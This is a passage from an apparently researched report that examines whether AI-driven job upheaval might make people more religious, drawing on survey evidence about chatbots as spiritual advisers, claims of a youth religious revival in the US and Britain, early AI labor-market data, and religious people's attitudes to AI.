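Some people also ask chatbots religious questions. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) reviews early studies of this and concludes that it happens particularly where religious authorities are distant, contested or unavailable. In such places, people who ask a chatbot might not otherwise have asked a priest. In the Nordic countries, by contrast, university chaplains offer conversations to students of any faith or none, according to *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026). If those students talk to a chatbot instead, many secular young people will lose one of their few contacts with clergy and a possible path to conversion.

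Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30% of American adults, and about two in five among Gen Z and millennials, consider spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's. The survey questioned 1,514 adults in November 2025, according to Christianity Daily's *American Christians say AI spiritual advice is as trustworthy*. Barna, a research firm that studies American Christianity, ran the survey with Gloo, a listed company, according to Gloo's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority in Americans’ Lives, New Research Reveals* (2026). Gloo sells technology to churches, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

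The question is flawed because an atheist who thinks pastors give worthless advice could agree that AI's advice is just as trustworthy. Answers from practicing Christians are more informative. Among them, 34% agreed and 60% disagreed, and Barna also found that 72% worried about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders. *Americans split on pastors using AI* (Foley, 2026) describes research that found most Americans wary of AI in matters of faith and largely skeptical that it can help people understand the Bible.

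People may accept AI as a private adviser more readily than as a preacher. Jackson has also studied visitors to Buddhist and Taoist temples where robots gave sermons. People found the robots less credible than human preachers, and listening to them reduced religious commitment. Neuroscience News' *Robo-Religion* reports that people also found a sermon less credible when they believed AI had written it, and quotes Jackson's explanation that "religious leaders need credibility, and robots aren't credible". So AI is unlikely to replace human preachers, but clergy who let it write their sermons could drive people away.

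Prayer may be hard to automate for a similar reason. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) describes an experimental tool, *Daily Thankful*, that picked out moments for which its users could give thanks. Participants felt that this diminished the essence of prayer, because searching their own day for such moments was part of the point. Another tool asked questions to prompt prayer, and participants felt judged by it.

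How far chatbots could offset a rise in religiosity depends on why people turn to religion. If they want comfort, a chatbot is a real alternative. Someone who would have prayed or called a pastor after a layoff may type out their worries to a chatbot instead. If they need the insurance a congregation provides, a chatbot is a poor substitute because it can't lend them money or look after their children. It might still help them claim benefits or find work, which might make them somewhat less likely to turn to a congregation, as access to credit did in Indonesia.

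Substitution is plausible but unproven, because none of this research follows people over time to see whether those who confide in chatbots later pray less or attend fewer services.

### Chatbots as a way into religion

Chatbots could also make people more religious. About four in ten practicing Christians told Barna that AI had helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. If it did help, it deepened the faith of people who were already religious. The finding suggests that many believers use chatbots alongside their church, as they might use a study Bible. Chatbots might also lead to conversions, though the newcomers who found San Francisco's Epic church through ChatGPT may already have been looking for a church.

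AI may also affect which religion people choose. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), a study by researchers at Brigham Young University and the B. H. Roberts Foundation, examined how twenty AI models answered questions about leaving one religion for another. None of the models urged anyone to change religion, but their answers subtly favored some conversions over others, even when the researchers reworded the questions. The study did not measure how people acted after reading the answers. If users follow such cues, some faiths could gain members at the expense of others without any change in how religious a country is overall.

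In Church Anew, Ryan Panzer speculates that AI could make people more religious in a different way, with chatbots sending them back to church because efficient work feels hollow. He offers this as a possible reason American secularization has slowed, and points to technology companies that treated efficiency as a virtue in itself while they laid people off. He has no data on whether heavy users of AI at work are more likely to attend church. The New Zealand results don't support his idea, since people with programming jobs there were less religious, but writing software is not the same as having a chatbot do half of one's office work.

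A few people go further and treat the chatbot itself as divine. TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* explores this with Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich. Scholars in the University of Groningen's *Is AI a religion* are less concerned with whether AI counts as a religion than with how easily it takes on religious authority. Someone who worships ChatGPT might tell a pollster that they believe in a higher power and that it matters a great deal to them. Their answers would raise a country's measured religiosity without adding a member to any congregation.

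## Is religion already reviving in the 2020s?

News outlets in the United States and Britain have reported a religious revival among the young, especially young men, which could be read as an early sign that AI upheaval is making people more religious. Reports about the United States often mix up three separate claims. There is good evidence that religion's decline has paused and mixed evidence that some young men have become more religious, but the large random surveys don't show a rise among Americans in general.

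### The pause in the United States

*Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (Cooperman, 2026) finds no clear evidence that any birth cohort Pew Research Center can track has become more religious in recent years. *Is religion making a comeback among young Americans?* (Mbah) reports that between 2020 and 2026, the share of adults who identify with a religion went from 71% to 70%, and monthly attendance went from 33% to 34%. Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America* (2025) reports that daily prayer and religious affiliation in the General Social Survey were about the same in 2024 as in 2022. Gallup's *Americans' Religious Engagement Holds at Lower Levels* (2026), however, reports that a record 24% of Americans said they had no religion in 2025.

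These figures don't prove that the decline is over. About 83% of the oldest Americans identify with a religion, compared with 59% of the youngest adults. As the young replace the old, affiliation should drop by about 2 points in six years even if nobody changes their mind, and a change that small is easy to miss in surveys of about 5,000 people. But the loss of faith within each generation, which used to add to the decline, does seem to have stopped.

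Some recent headlines about attendance are also less impressive than they sound. Religion Unplugged's *US Religious Attendance Holds Steady, With Mixed Results For Young Adults* (2026) reports that attendance is at its highest since Pew began tracking this measure, but Pew began in July 2020, when the pandemic had closed many churches. The American Time Use Survey, which asks people what they did the day before, goes back further. Among adults interviewed about a Sunday, 21% had been to a service in 2019, 14% in 2021 and 17% in 2024, so attendance had recovered only part of its loss.

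### Young men and the youngest adults

Gallup's *Rise in Young Men's Religiosity Realigns Gender Gaps* (2026) offers the most striking evidence for a revival. Among men aged 18 to 29, 42% said in 2024–2025 that religion was very important to them, up from 28% in 2022–2023. The share who attended services at least monthly rose from 33% to 40%. The share with a religious affiliation hardly changed, from 61% to 63%, so if the rise is real, it mostly reflects stronger commitment among men who already had a religion.

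Gallup asked only 295 young men in 2024–2025 how important religion was to them, with a margin of error of 7 points, according to Associated Press' *What a new Gallup poll shows about young men's religious revival*. If the earlier sample was about as large, the true rise could be from 4 to 24 points. The social scientist Ryan Burge, quoted in Religion Unplugged's *No Revival, Just a Rift*, says such a large change in two years "should give us caution".

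A much bigger survey, of 40,000 adults in 2025, found no rise. The research institute PRRI (2026) reports that 20% of young men and 21% of young women attended services weekly, the same as in 2024. But the share of young women with no religion rose from 29% in 2013 to 43% in 2025, when it was 35% among young men. Young men can therefore seem to have become more religious, compared with young women, even if they haven't changed.

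Both surveys could be right about attendance, because Gallup counted people who go monthly and PRRI counted those who go weekly. A man who used to go at Christmas and now goes once a month would appear only in Gallup's rise. PRRI's researchers, writing in Baptist News Global, add that Gallup interviews people by phone, and people may exaggerate their churchgoing more to an interviewer than on a web form. But this could explain the rise only if young men exaggerated more than they did two years earlier, which would itself suggest that religion has gained standing among them.

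Pew's 2026 study adds another puzzle, because the youngest adults attend services more than people only slightly older.

| | Aged about 18–22 | Aged about 23–26 | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend at least monthly | 41% | 27% | 33% |
| Pray daily | 34% | 26% | 47% |
| Say religion is very important | 36% | 27% | 44% |
| Identify with a religion | 59% | 50% | 70% |

Among the youngest respondents, 47% of men and 35% of women attend religious services monthly, a reversal of the usual gender gap that Pew had not seen before. Republicans attend more than Democrats (55% to 31%), though young Democrats attend more than several older age groups in their party.

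The most likely explanation is that many of these people still live with their parents, as 56% of Americans aged 18 to 24 did in 2022, and may go to church with them. Pew Research Center found a similar gap in 2014, when the youngest adults were 5 points more likely than the next cohort to attend monthly, but by 2023–24 they were 3 points less likely. Today's gap is 14 points, which is a reason to take it more seriously, though the samples are small and Pew has drawn the age groups differently. If those born from 2004 to 2008 still attend at about the same rate in 2030, they will have broken the earlier pattern.

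Even so, they would not be unusually religious by past standards. Today's 18- to 22-year-olds are no more religious than that age group was in 2014, and less religious than it was in 2007, according to Catholic Standard's *Pew*. Conversion figures don't support a revival either. In Pew's Landscape Study of 2023–24, 26% of people aged 18 to 24 were former Christians and 5% were converts to Christianity. Catholicism, which features in many stories about young converts, had gained 1% of this age group and lost 12%.

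### The Quiet Revival in Britain

In April 2025, the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published a report, *The Quiet Revival*. In the YouGov polls it used, the share of adults who were Christian and went to church at least monthly rose from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. Among those aged 18 to 24, the share rose from 4% to 16%, according to *Is there a religious revival in Britain?*, a paper from the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen). If those figures were right, the change would be much larger than any in the United States, even though Britain is more secular.

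YouGov's respondents belonged to an online panel and had signed up to answer surveys for rewards. Surveys that choose addresses at random show nothing similar. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (2026) reports that in the Labour Force Survey, which interviews more than 50,000 people in a typical quarter, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who identify as Christian dropped from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in summer 2025. In the British Social Attitudes survey, 8% of that age group were churchgoing Christians in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

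The Bible Society withdrew its report on 26 March 2026. Its chief executive, Paul Williams, said in a statement carried by Anglican Ink (2026) that YouGov had failed to switch on important quality controls. YouGov accepted full responsibility and said the sample contained enough fraudulent respondents to shift the main result by a few points, but it can't tell how large the full effect was. David Voas, a scholar of religion at University College London, partly blamed the Bible Society. He said at an online briefing, reported by Religion News Service (2026), that experts had explained the likely errors to the society for most of a year.

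YouGov planned to repeat the survey in 2026 with better controls, but the Bible Society does not seem to have published a result by early December. The society still thinks a renewal is under way and points to rising Bible sales and baptisms, according to The Daily Declaration's *Bible Society Stands by ‘Quiet Revival’ Despite YouGov Poll Error*. Both could rise without a revival, because existing believers buy Bibles and baptism counts leave out people who stopped attending church.

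The Bible Society also argues that young British Christians practise their religion more than older ones. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) finds the same pattern, but shows that it predates the pandemic. Only 25% of people under 35 identify as Christian, compared with 52% of those 55 and over, so the young people who do are probably the more committed ones.

NatCen also explains why a vicar might mistakenly believe there is a revival. Weekly attendance fell from 18% in 2017 to 9% in 2025 among people aged 70 and over, and from 5% to 4% among those under 35. In a parish with 100 residents in each group, the congregation would have gone from 5 young and 18 old people to 4 young and 9 old, so it would look younger even though fewer young people came.

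Other religions in Britain have probably not had a revival either. In 2025, 23% of people who belonged to a non-Christian religion attended services weekly, down from 39% in 2019. But the 2024 figure was also 39%, and about 250 respondents a year are too few to measure such changes well.

Some polls still show strong growth. The Evangelical Alliance reports that an October 2025 poll by Whitestone Insight found 30% of men aged 18 to 24 were practising Christians, counting those who watched services online. *Nearly a third of UK evangelicals are new, survey finds* (2026), in Evangelicals Now, reports another poll in which nearly a third of British evangelicals said they had started attending Sunday services in the past year or two. If so, evangelical congregations grew by almost half in that time, unless many others left. But in the British Social Attitudes survey, 5% of adults attended a Christian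 service weekly in both 2024 and 2025.

### How a few false answers can produce a revival

An imaginary online poll surveys 2,000 adults each year, 200 of them aged 18 to 24. In both years, 5% of young people and 10% of everyone else actually go to church monthly. Every answer in the first year is genuine. In the second year, 20 of the 200 young responses come from people who click through surveys for the reward or from one person using several accounts, and 15 of those 20 report going to church monthly.

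| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine young churchgoers | 10 of 200 | 9 of 180 |
| False young churchgoers | 0 | 15 of 20 |
| Churchgoing, ages 18–24 | 5% | 12% |
| Churchgoing, all 2,000 adults | 9.5% | 10.2% |

Only 1% of respondents were fake, but they made churchgoing among the young appear to more than double. They barely changed the national figure, so checking that figure would not reveal the problem. A larger sample with the same proportion of fake respondents would be just as misleading.

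False respondents are especially common in groups that pollsters find hard to recruit. YouGov explains that fraudsters claim to belong to these groups because they expect more surveys and rewards. The Bible Society's poll was unusually exposed to this fraud because it set quotas for young people from each ethnic group.

*The Quiet Revival* reported that 16% of 18- to 24-year-olds were churchgoing Christians. If the true figure was 4%, bogus respondents who all claimed to be churchgoing Christians would have had to make up about one in eight of the young sample to produce that result. That is plausible, because when Pew Research Center asked members of an online panel whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of the young members said yes.

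AI may make this problem worse. The political scientist Sean Westwood has shown that language models can take such surveys under several identities and pass the fraud checks. AI could produce reports of a revival without making anyone more religious. YouGov has not said, however, that language models gave the false answers in 2024.

### The rest of the world

Worldwide, religion has been steady. Gallup's *Drop in U.S. Religiosity Among Largest in World* (2025) reports the share of people in each country who say religion is an important part of their daily life. The median across countries has averaged 81% since 2007 and was 83% in 2024. That could be a very small rise, but the median gives Iceland the same weight as India, so it is a poor guide to the number of religious people.

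The share of Americans who call religion important in their daily life dropped from 66% in 2015 to 49% in 2025. Religion has also fallen steeply in several places outside the North Atlantic, including Chile and Türkiye, where Gallup has recorded ten-year drops of roughly the same size. Gallup did not compare these changes with AI use. Among the countries with steep falls, heavy AI use is best documented in the United States. Most of the years from 2015 to 2025 came before ChatGPT, so AI can hardly have caused the whole American decline, but widespread chatbot use has not returned the share to its earlier level either.

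Religious growth in Africa and among migrants fits the argument about AI poorly. Mahlobo and Kotkin describe African Pentecostal churches as a way for poor city-dwellers to get ahead, partly by freeing them from demands to share their savings with relatives. They also report that most Sunday worshippers in London are not white. High church attendance in London may therefore be due more to immigration than to existing residents becoming more religious.

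### The case that something has changed

In a report for Chapman University, Mahlobo and Kotkin make a broad case for a revival, but they concede that religion is still declining in most Western countries and call the shift away from strict secularism modest. Their evidence includes the American pause, signs of rising attendance among young men, growing enrollment in religious schools, the larger families of believers, and a friendlier attitude to religion among scientists and public intellectuals.

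Much of this would matter even without AI. A population can become more religious without any conversions if religious families have more children than others. Enrollment at one network of evangelical schools rose by 12% between the 2019 and 2020 school years, when the pandemic was disrupting public schools.

Their figures on education are more relevant here. In an American survey of nearly 85,000 people in 2022–2023, about 30% of those with graduate degrees attended services weekly, compared with 23% of those who had only finished high school. In Europe, however, 7% of people with postgraduate degrees attended, compared with 15% of those with a secondary education. If hardship were filling American churches today, we would expect less educated people to attend more. The pattern also means that many American office workers whose jobs AI might take already have a congregation to turn to, while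 few of their European counterparts do.

The best evidence for some kind of revival is that Gallup and Pew, using separate random samples, both found unusually high religious attendance among young men. A real but limited rise among young American men, mainly conservative ones, seems more likely than not. It would be too small to make the country as a whole more religious, and it might not last.

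### Could AI be the cause?

None of these surveys tested whether AI contributed to the changes they found, and no other study seems to have done so. The New Zealand research by Jackson and colleagues comes closest in design, but its data end in 2020.

The timing only partly fits AI as a cause. According to America Magazine (2025), the Christian share of Americans had been fairly stable since 2019, about three years before ChatGPT was released. Religious attendance among young Republican men has been rising since 2018–2019, and religious affiliation among young men since 2016–2017. Young men's monthly attendance and the importance they say religion has to them changed most sharply between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025, when chatbots were spreading, but that period also included the recovery from the pandemic and a presidential election.

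The ages also don't fit well with the idea that worry about AI is making people more religious. People aged 23 to 26 are likely to be looking for a first office job or to have just started one, so they have more reason than students to worry about AI. Yet they are the least religious age group in Pew's study. Students could still be anxious about their future careers. AI might also keep attendance up for longer without young people finding new comfort in religion. If it makes first jobs scarce, more of them will stay in their parents' homes and perhaps keep going to their parents' church.

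A better test would compare people by occupation. Researchers could ask the same translators, programmers, electricians and nurses about religion before and after AI reached their work. If monthly attendance rose by 6 points among the translators and programmers, who are most exposed to AI, and by 5 points among the others, AI's effect on the most exposed would be about 1 point, and the other 5 would need another explanation. This comparison would miss any fear of AI that electricians shared with translators, so researchers would also need to compare regions or countries that adopted AI at different times. So far, Gallup has found no strong differences by education or region behind the trend among young men. That is slight evidence against AI as the cause, since AI should threaten some kinds of work and some places more than others.

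Politics fits the American data better than AI does. Since 2022–2023, religious attendance has risen by 7 points among young Republican men and 8 among young Republican women, but by only 3 among young Democratic men and hardly at all among young Democratic women. There is no obvious reason AI layoffs would affect Republicans more than Democrats. But young Republicans were more religious beforehand, and the studies of disasters suggest that frightened people turn to religion mostly when they already have one. The difference between the parties therefore doesn't rule out AI as a cause.

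Burge told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that religion attracts young white men because they feel more accepted there than in other institutions, and because men dominate it. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why attendance rose just as much among young Republican women.

Researchers could also ask newcomers why they came. Some technology workers in San Francisco already mention anxiety about AI, but they are a small group who build the systems themselves, so their reasons may not be typical. A useful survey would include converts and returning members across the country and start with an open question that doesn't mention AI, since a prompt would lead some people to agree. It would also need to compare their answers with the reasons given by people who joined before 2022. Worry about the future has long brought some people to church, and a newcomer who now blames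 AI for that worry might have blamed something else five years earlier.

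## How large a rise could AI upheaval cause?

By late 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States, which has some of the most detailed data. But American firms seemed to be hiring fewer young people for work AI does well. Premise 1 is that AI will make many people insecure for a long time, so current figures can only test how that might begin.

### Jobs so far

The clearest sign of trouble comes from payroll records. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with workers of the same age in other occupations. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the first group and grew by about 10% in the second. Employment in the first group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace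 with the second, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

AI may not be the whole cause. The gap shrinks when the team accounts for education, and it is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall in early-career employment, but no strong link between that fall and firms' adoption of AI.

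In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, although a fall in hiring should leave more of them unemployed. They compared Americans aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree with the same group in earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. The unemployment rate was nearly 2 points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but were not searching, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

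Both findings could be correct. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but serves coffee counts as employed, though not as a programmer. She has lost a career more than an income, so she resembles the Egyptian graduates more than the Indonesian teachers. Other graduates have found no work. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an engineering graduate who sent about 450 applications, had about 19 interviews and received no offers. Economists are unsure how much AI is to blame for such cases.

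Figures for the wider economy are equally mixed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment is 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, but high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports about 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, a small number for a country with well over 100 million workers. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

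### Two forecasts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, about AI's effect on the American economy. The economists expected AI to improve greatly by 2030 but the economy to stay close to its usual trends. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, they expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

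Those 10 million people would be about 3.6% of adults, using the conversion in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute post that summarizes the study. AI has advanced quickly since the survey ended in February 2026, so 14% may now be too low. But raising it would not change the 3.6%, which already assumes rapid progress. The economists were much less sure about the 3.6%, and their range for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%.

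The alarming forecast comes from Anthropic, an AI developer. *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (Euronews, 2026) describes three scenarios for 2030. In one, the economy grows by 15% a year while nearly a fifth of office workers have no job. Even if half of American workers have office jobs, that would be only about 6% of adults. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could push overall unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The top of that range would be about 12% of adults. But in July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

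### Fear of AI

More people fear losing work to AI than have lost it. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. People are more pessimistic about jobs nationally than about their own. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports an Elon University survey in which 83% of adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

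Young Americans are catching up with their elders in expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. The share of Americans under 30 who told Pew they expected this rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026 (Cross 2026, *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey*).

If worry about society alone made people more religious, these figures would suggest that a rise could start before many people lose their jobs. But Americans were also very worried in late 2008, and the share who called religion important did not change.

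None of these figures measures fear of catastrophe, like that of Hutchinson's parishioners, which would matter more if religiosity responds mainly to mortal danger.

### How AI upheaval differs from other shocks

The effect sizes in earlier research come from events that differ from AI upheaval in several ways.

| Feature | Earthquake | Recession | Epidemic | AI upheaval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictability** | Almost none | Some | Later waves only | Years of general warning, little personal warning |
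| **Duration** | Minutes, then years of rebuilding | A few years | A few years | Possibly decades |
| **Breadth** | One region | A minority lose work, most worry | Nearly everyone | Young office workers first |
| **Threat to life** | High | Low in rich countries | High | Low, unless AI causes a disaster |
| **Loss of purpose without loss of income** | Rare | Rare | Some workers on paid leave | Possibly widespread |

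**Predictability.** Advance warning of a loss should weaken religious coping but strengthen religious insurance, since families have time to join a congregation before it happens. But people can't always prevent a loss they foresee. Bentzen cites a study of Israeli women during the 2006 Lebanon war, which found that reciting psalms reduced anxiety about the war but not about everyday problems they could control. In the Elon survey, 52% of Americans agreed that AI will leave most workers with little control over their futures, so even expected layoffs might lead people to pray.

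The layoffs may also come in bursts. Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, and he finds that companies tend to automate when the economy slows (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in good years and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. If AI follows this pattern, clerks could keep their jobs through years of warnings and then lose them suddenly in a recession.

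**Duration.** A longer upheaval should raise religiosity more, mainly because children would grow up in it. The extra time would add less through the two mechanisms that affect adults. Prayer in Germany declined during the second wave of COVID-19, and a congregation cannot support the same families forever. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labor economist Guy Berger (2026) doubts that there will be one long crisis. He expects painful changes to reach different occupations at different times over years or decades, without persistent mass unemployment. People might then react little to each change, as they do to earthquakes in places that have them often.

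If AI put many people out of work at once, religion would be more useful for coping than as insurance, because fewer members of a congregation would still have wages to share. At present the shock is narrow and falls on Americans in their early to mid-twenties, who are less religious than older adults. Many of them have little faith to deepen and no congregation to ask for help.

Job losses seldom endanger lives in rich countries, so the need to cope should raise religiosity less than it does after an earthquake. Poor countries could be different. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose work Karger and colleagues review, argue that AI could make it harder for developing countries to grow as they did in the twentieth century. Slower growth could delay secularization there.

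**Loss of purpose.** People who lose their purpose but not their income don't need a congregation's money, so insurance should not affect them. They may still turn to religion for meaning, which is a form of coping. If this has any effect, it should make them more religious, but earthquakes, recessions and epidemics provide almost no evidence about how much.

### A rough estimate

Combining the effect sizes gives a sense of how large a change in religiosity might be over ten years.

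| Part | Assumption | Change in religiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Personal channel | 15% of adults lose work for good, and each responds as people do to a partner's death (4 points) | +0.6 points |
| Societal channel | Everyone responds as people near an earthquake do | Up to +7.6 points, fading within about a decade |
| Offset from automation | Religion declines as fast as it did in countries with many robots | −3 points per decade |

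If only people who lose their work respond, the net change is 0.6 − 3, or −2.4 points. If the whole society responds as strongly as people do to an earthquake, the net change is 7.6 − 3, or +4.6 points. The 0.6 and 7.6 can't be added together, because a response by everyone would already include the people who lost their jobs.

These numbers come from different scales, so they show only orders of magnitude. The 4 points are a difference in the chance that a person attends services monthly or considers religion important. The 7.6 points are a change in people's ratings of God's importance, on a scale from 0 to 100. The offset is based on the share of people who call religion important in their daily lives, with a 3% decline counted as 3 points.

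Most of the assumptions favor a rise. Permanent job loss for 15% of adults exceeds even Amodei's forecast, unless many others stop looking for work. With the economists' 3.6% instead of 15%, the personal channel would add only about 0.1 points. The assumed 4-point effect is also generous, since Molteni found no robust effect of any personal misfortune except a partner's death.

The number of lost jobs makes little difference through this channel. If every adult lost work for good, that would add 4 points, just enough to outweigh the offset. The result depends much more on how people respond to a threat to society as a whole.

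That response could easily be weaker than 7.6 points. If years of warnings about AI reduce it to about 2 points, as found in earthquake-prone districts, the top of the range falls from +4.6 to −1, so religiosity declines across the whole range. Religiosity rises only if the societal response exceeds 3 points.

The estimate also doesn't show when the change would happen. Suppose a single shock raises religiosity by 7.6 points, the rise fades steadily over ten years, and automation lowers religiosity by 0.3 points a year. Religiosity would be 2.3 points above its starting level after five years, back to that level after about seven, and 3 points below it after ten. A politician could therefore face a more religious electorate at the next election but a less religious one two elections later.

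The offset is uncertain, and without it the range would be 0.6 to 7.6 points. Even a rise of 7.6 points would be less than half the size of the 17-point drop between 2015 and 2025 in the share of Americans who call religion important.

### Income support, recovery and disaster

Income support would mainly weaken the insurance mechanism. If the whole personal channel came from insurance, and unemployment benefits reduced the effect of hardship by 80%, as credit did in Indonesia, the channel's 0.6 points would shrink to about 0.1. Benefits would do less to calm a parent who fears her children will never find work.

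The way governments support people could affect how religious they become. Amodei proposes insurance for workers whom AI forces into lower-paid jobs, and a basic income if demand for human labor falls permanently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, would instead use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Both plans replace lost wages. But if Siegman is right that people would turn to religion for the other things work gave them, a basic income would allow a larger revival than a jobs program would.

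In the forecasting survey, 57% of the public supported a job guarantee and 48% supported a basic income, while economists were less supportive of both. People may also seek out a congregation because they don't expect the state to help. Only 11% of American workers are highly confident that government agencies would be helpful if AI significantly affected their jobs. In Britain, Fenton and Shannahan raise the possibility that rising defense spending will come at the expense of welfare.

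If employment recovered quickly, most of the personal channel would disappear, because it depends on people losing work for good. Briggs earlier said displaced workers would move to new positions. Children would also not live with insecurity long enough for it to shape their religion, while automation could keep weakening religion after employment recovered. A brief crisis could still have a lasting effect if it brought people into strict churches, as the 1927 flood did.

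A lethal disaster caused by AI would make a large rise much more likely. It would be sudden and frightening, so the earthquake estimate would apply to it better than to layoffs. It might also reduce the offset, since people who had just seen a machine kill thousands would have less faith that machines can solve their problems. But bereavement alone would barely change the national figure. If 50,000 Americans lost a partner, no poll of the country could detect a 4-point rise among them. The September 2001 attacks suggest that a single disaster would raise attendance for only a few weeks, unless people expected more to follow.

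### Abundance without work

None of the evidence on insecurity covers a country where everyone has a comfortable income but few people have jobs. The Ecuadorian families who received more money still had to work, and so did most of the British people whose religiosity fell when their household income rose. The Egyptian graduates did not get the careers they expected, but they were not well off.

Retired people are a closer comparison, since many live comfortably without work. But they stop working at an age when everyone expects it and usually feel they have earned their pensions, unlike a 30-year-old on a basic income. Older people are also more religious for reasons unrelated to retirement, so comparing retirees with workers would reveal little about how a basic income would affect a 30-year-old's religiosity.

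Work matters to people for more than money. In the Elon survey, 70% of workers said that paid work was extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 81% said the same about their role in their family. Among all adults, 65% agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. But expecting people to lose purpose doesn't show that they would look for it in religion. They might find it in raising children, politics or sport.

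The abundance might not feel secure either. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050. Everyone else could be comfortable and still depend on payments that a later government might cut. Insecurity theory would then predict more religion than in a country with the same average income but dependable benefits. To learn whether losing purpose by itself makes people more religious, researchers would need to study people without work who trust that their income will last.

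## What religious people think of AI

Premise 4 is that religious people want different things from AI than everyone else does. If they wanted the same things, even a large rise in religiosity would leave AI politics much as it is. In some surveys, believers are more afraid of AI, and in others they are more willing to ask it for advice. These findings are compatible because the surveys measure different attitudes, and one person can hold all of them. A deacon might worry about what AI will do to her grandchildren, use it to write the parish newsletter, ask it whether to forgive her brother, and want the government to regulate it.

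| Attitude | Religious people compared with others |
|---|---|
| Fear or dislike of AI | Slightly more of it in most surveys |
| Use of AI | More frequent among practicing Christians in the United States |
| Trust in AI's advice | More willing to ask for moral advice, but worried about AI as a spiritual authority |
| Support for regulation | Little direct evidence, but most voters of all kinds want caution |

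### Fear and dislike of AI

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys that provide the most direct evidence of fear about AI. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. In a sample of 411 religious Americans, the more religious ones tended to see AI as a threat. Since everyone in the American survey was already religious, it bears more on whether believers would become more religious than on whether nonbelievers would convert.

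The American survey also tested three possible reasons. One was aversion to "playing God", the feeling that people should not take powers that belong to God or nature. Another was the belief that God created humans in his own image, which could make a thinking machine look like a counterfeit. The third was how progressive people's moral views were. The study concludes that social identity and moral views on interfering with nature may explain the link. That is plausible, but people who already dislike AI may also be quicker to agree that its makers are playing God.

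Jackson and colleagues, who proposed that automation weakens religion, give a better estimate of the size of the difference. In their analysis of a 2019–2020 Pew survey of 32,330 people in 20 countries and territories, people who considered religion more important were slightly less likely to call AI and robots good for society (a correlation of −0.08). In a 2017 survey of 4,135 Americans, those who attended services more often were slightly less enthusiastic about machines doing most human work (−0.09).

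These differences are small. If half of a population were religious and half liked AI, a correlation of −0.08 would mean that 46% of religious people liked AI, compared with 54% of everyone else.

The link does not seem to come from a general dislike of science. In the international survey, it remained after the team controlled for sex, age, and views of science and space travel. Religious people also differed much less from others in their views of science than in their views of AI. *Religion and views of science* (Fahmy, 2025) reports that Americans are split over whether religion and science are compatible, but more of them see science as good for society than as harmful.

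Jackson's team also asked 498 religious people to compare AI and robotics with four other fields on 7-point scales. They rated AI and robotics as less compatible with religion than mathematics (by 0.6 points) and medicine (by 1.4 points). They also associated AI and robotics with playing God more than they did any other field, including medicine, where doctors make life-and-death decisions. This supports the explanation in *God or the Machine?*, though again only among people who were already religious.

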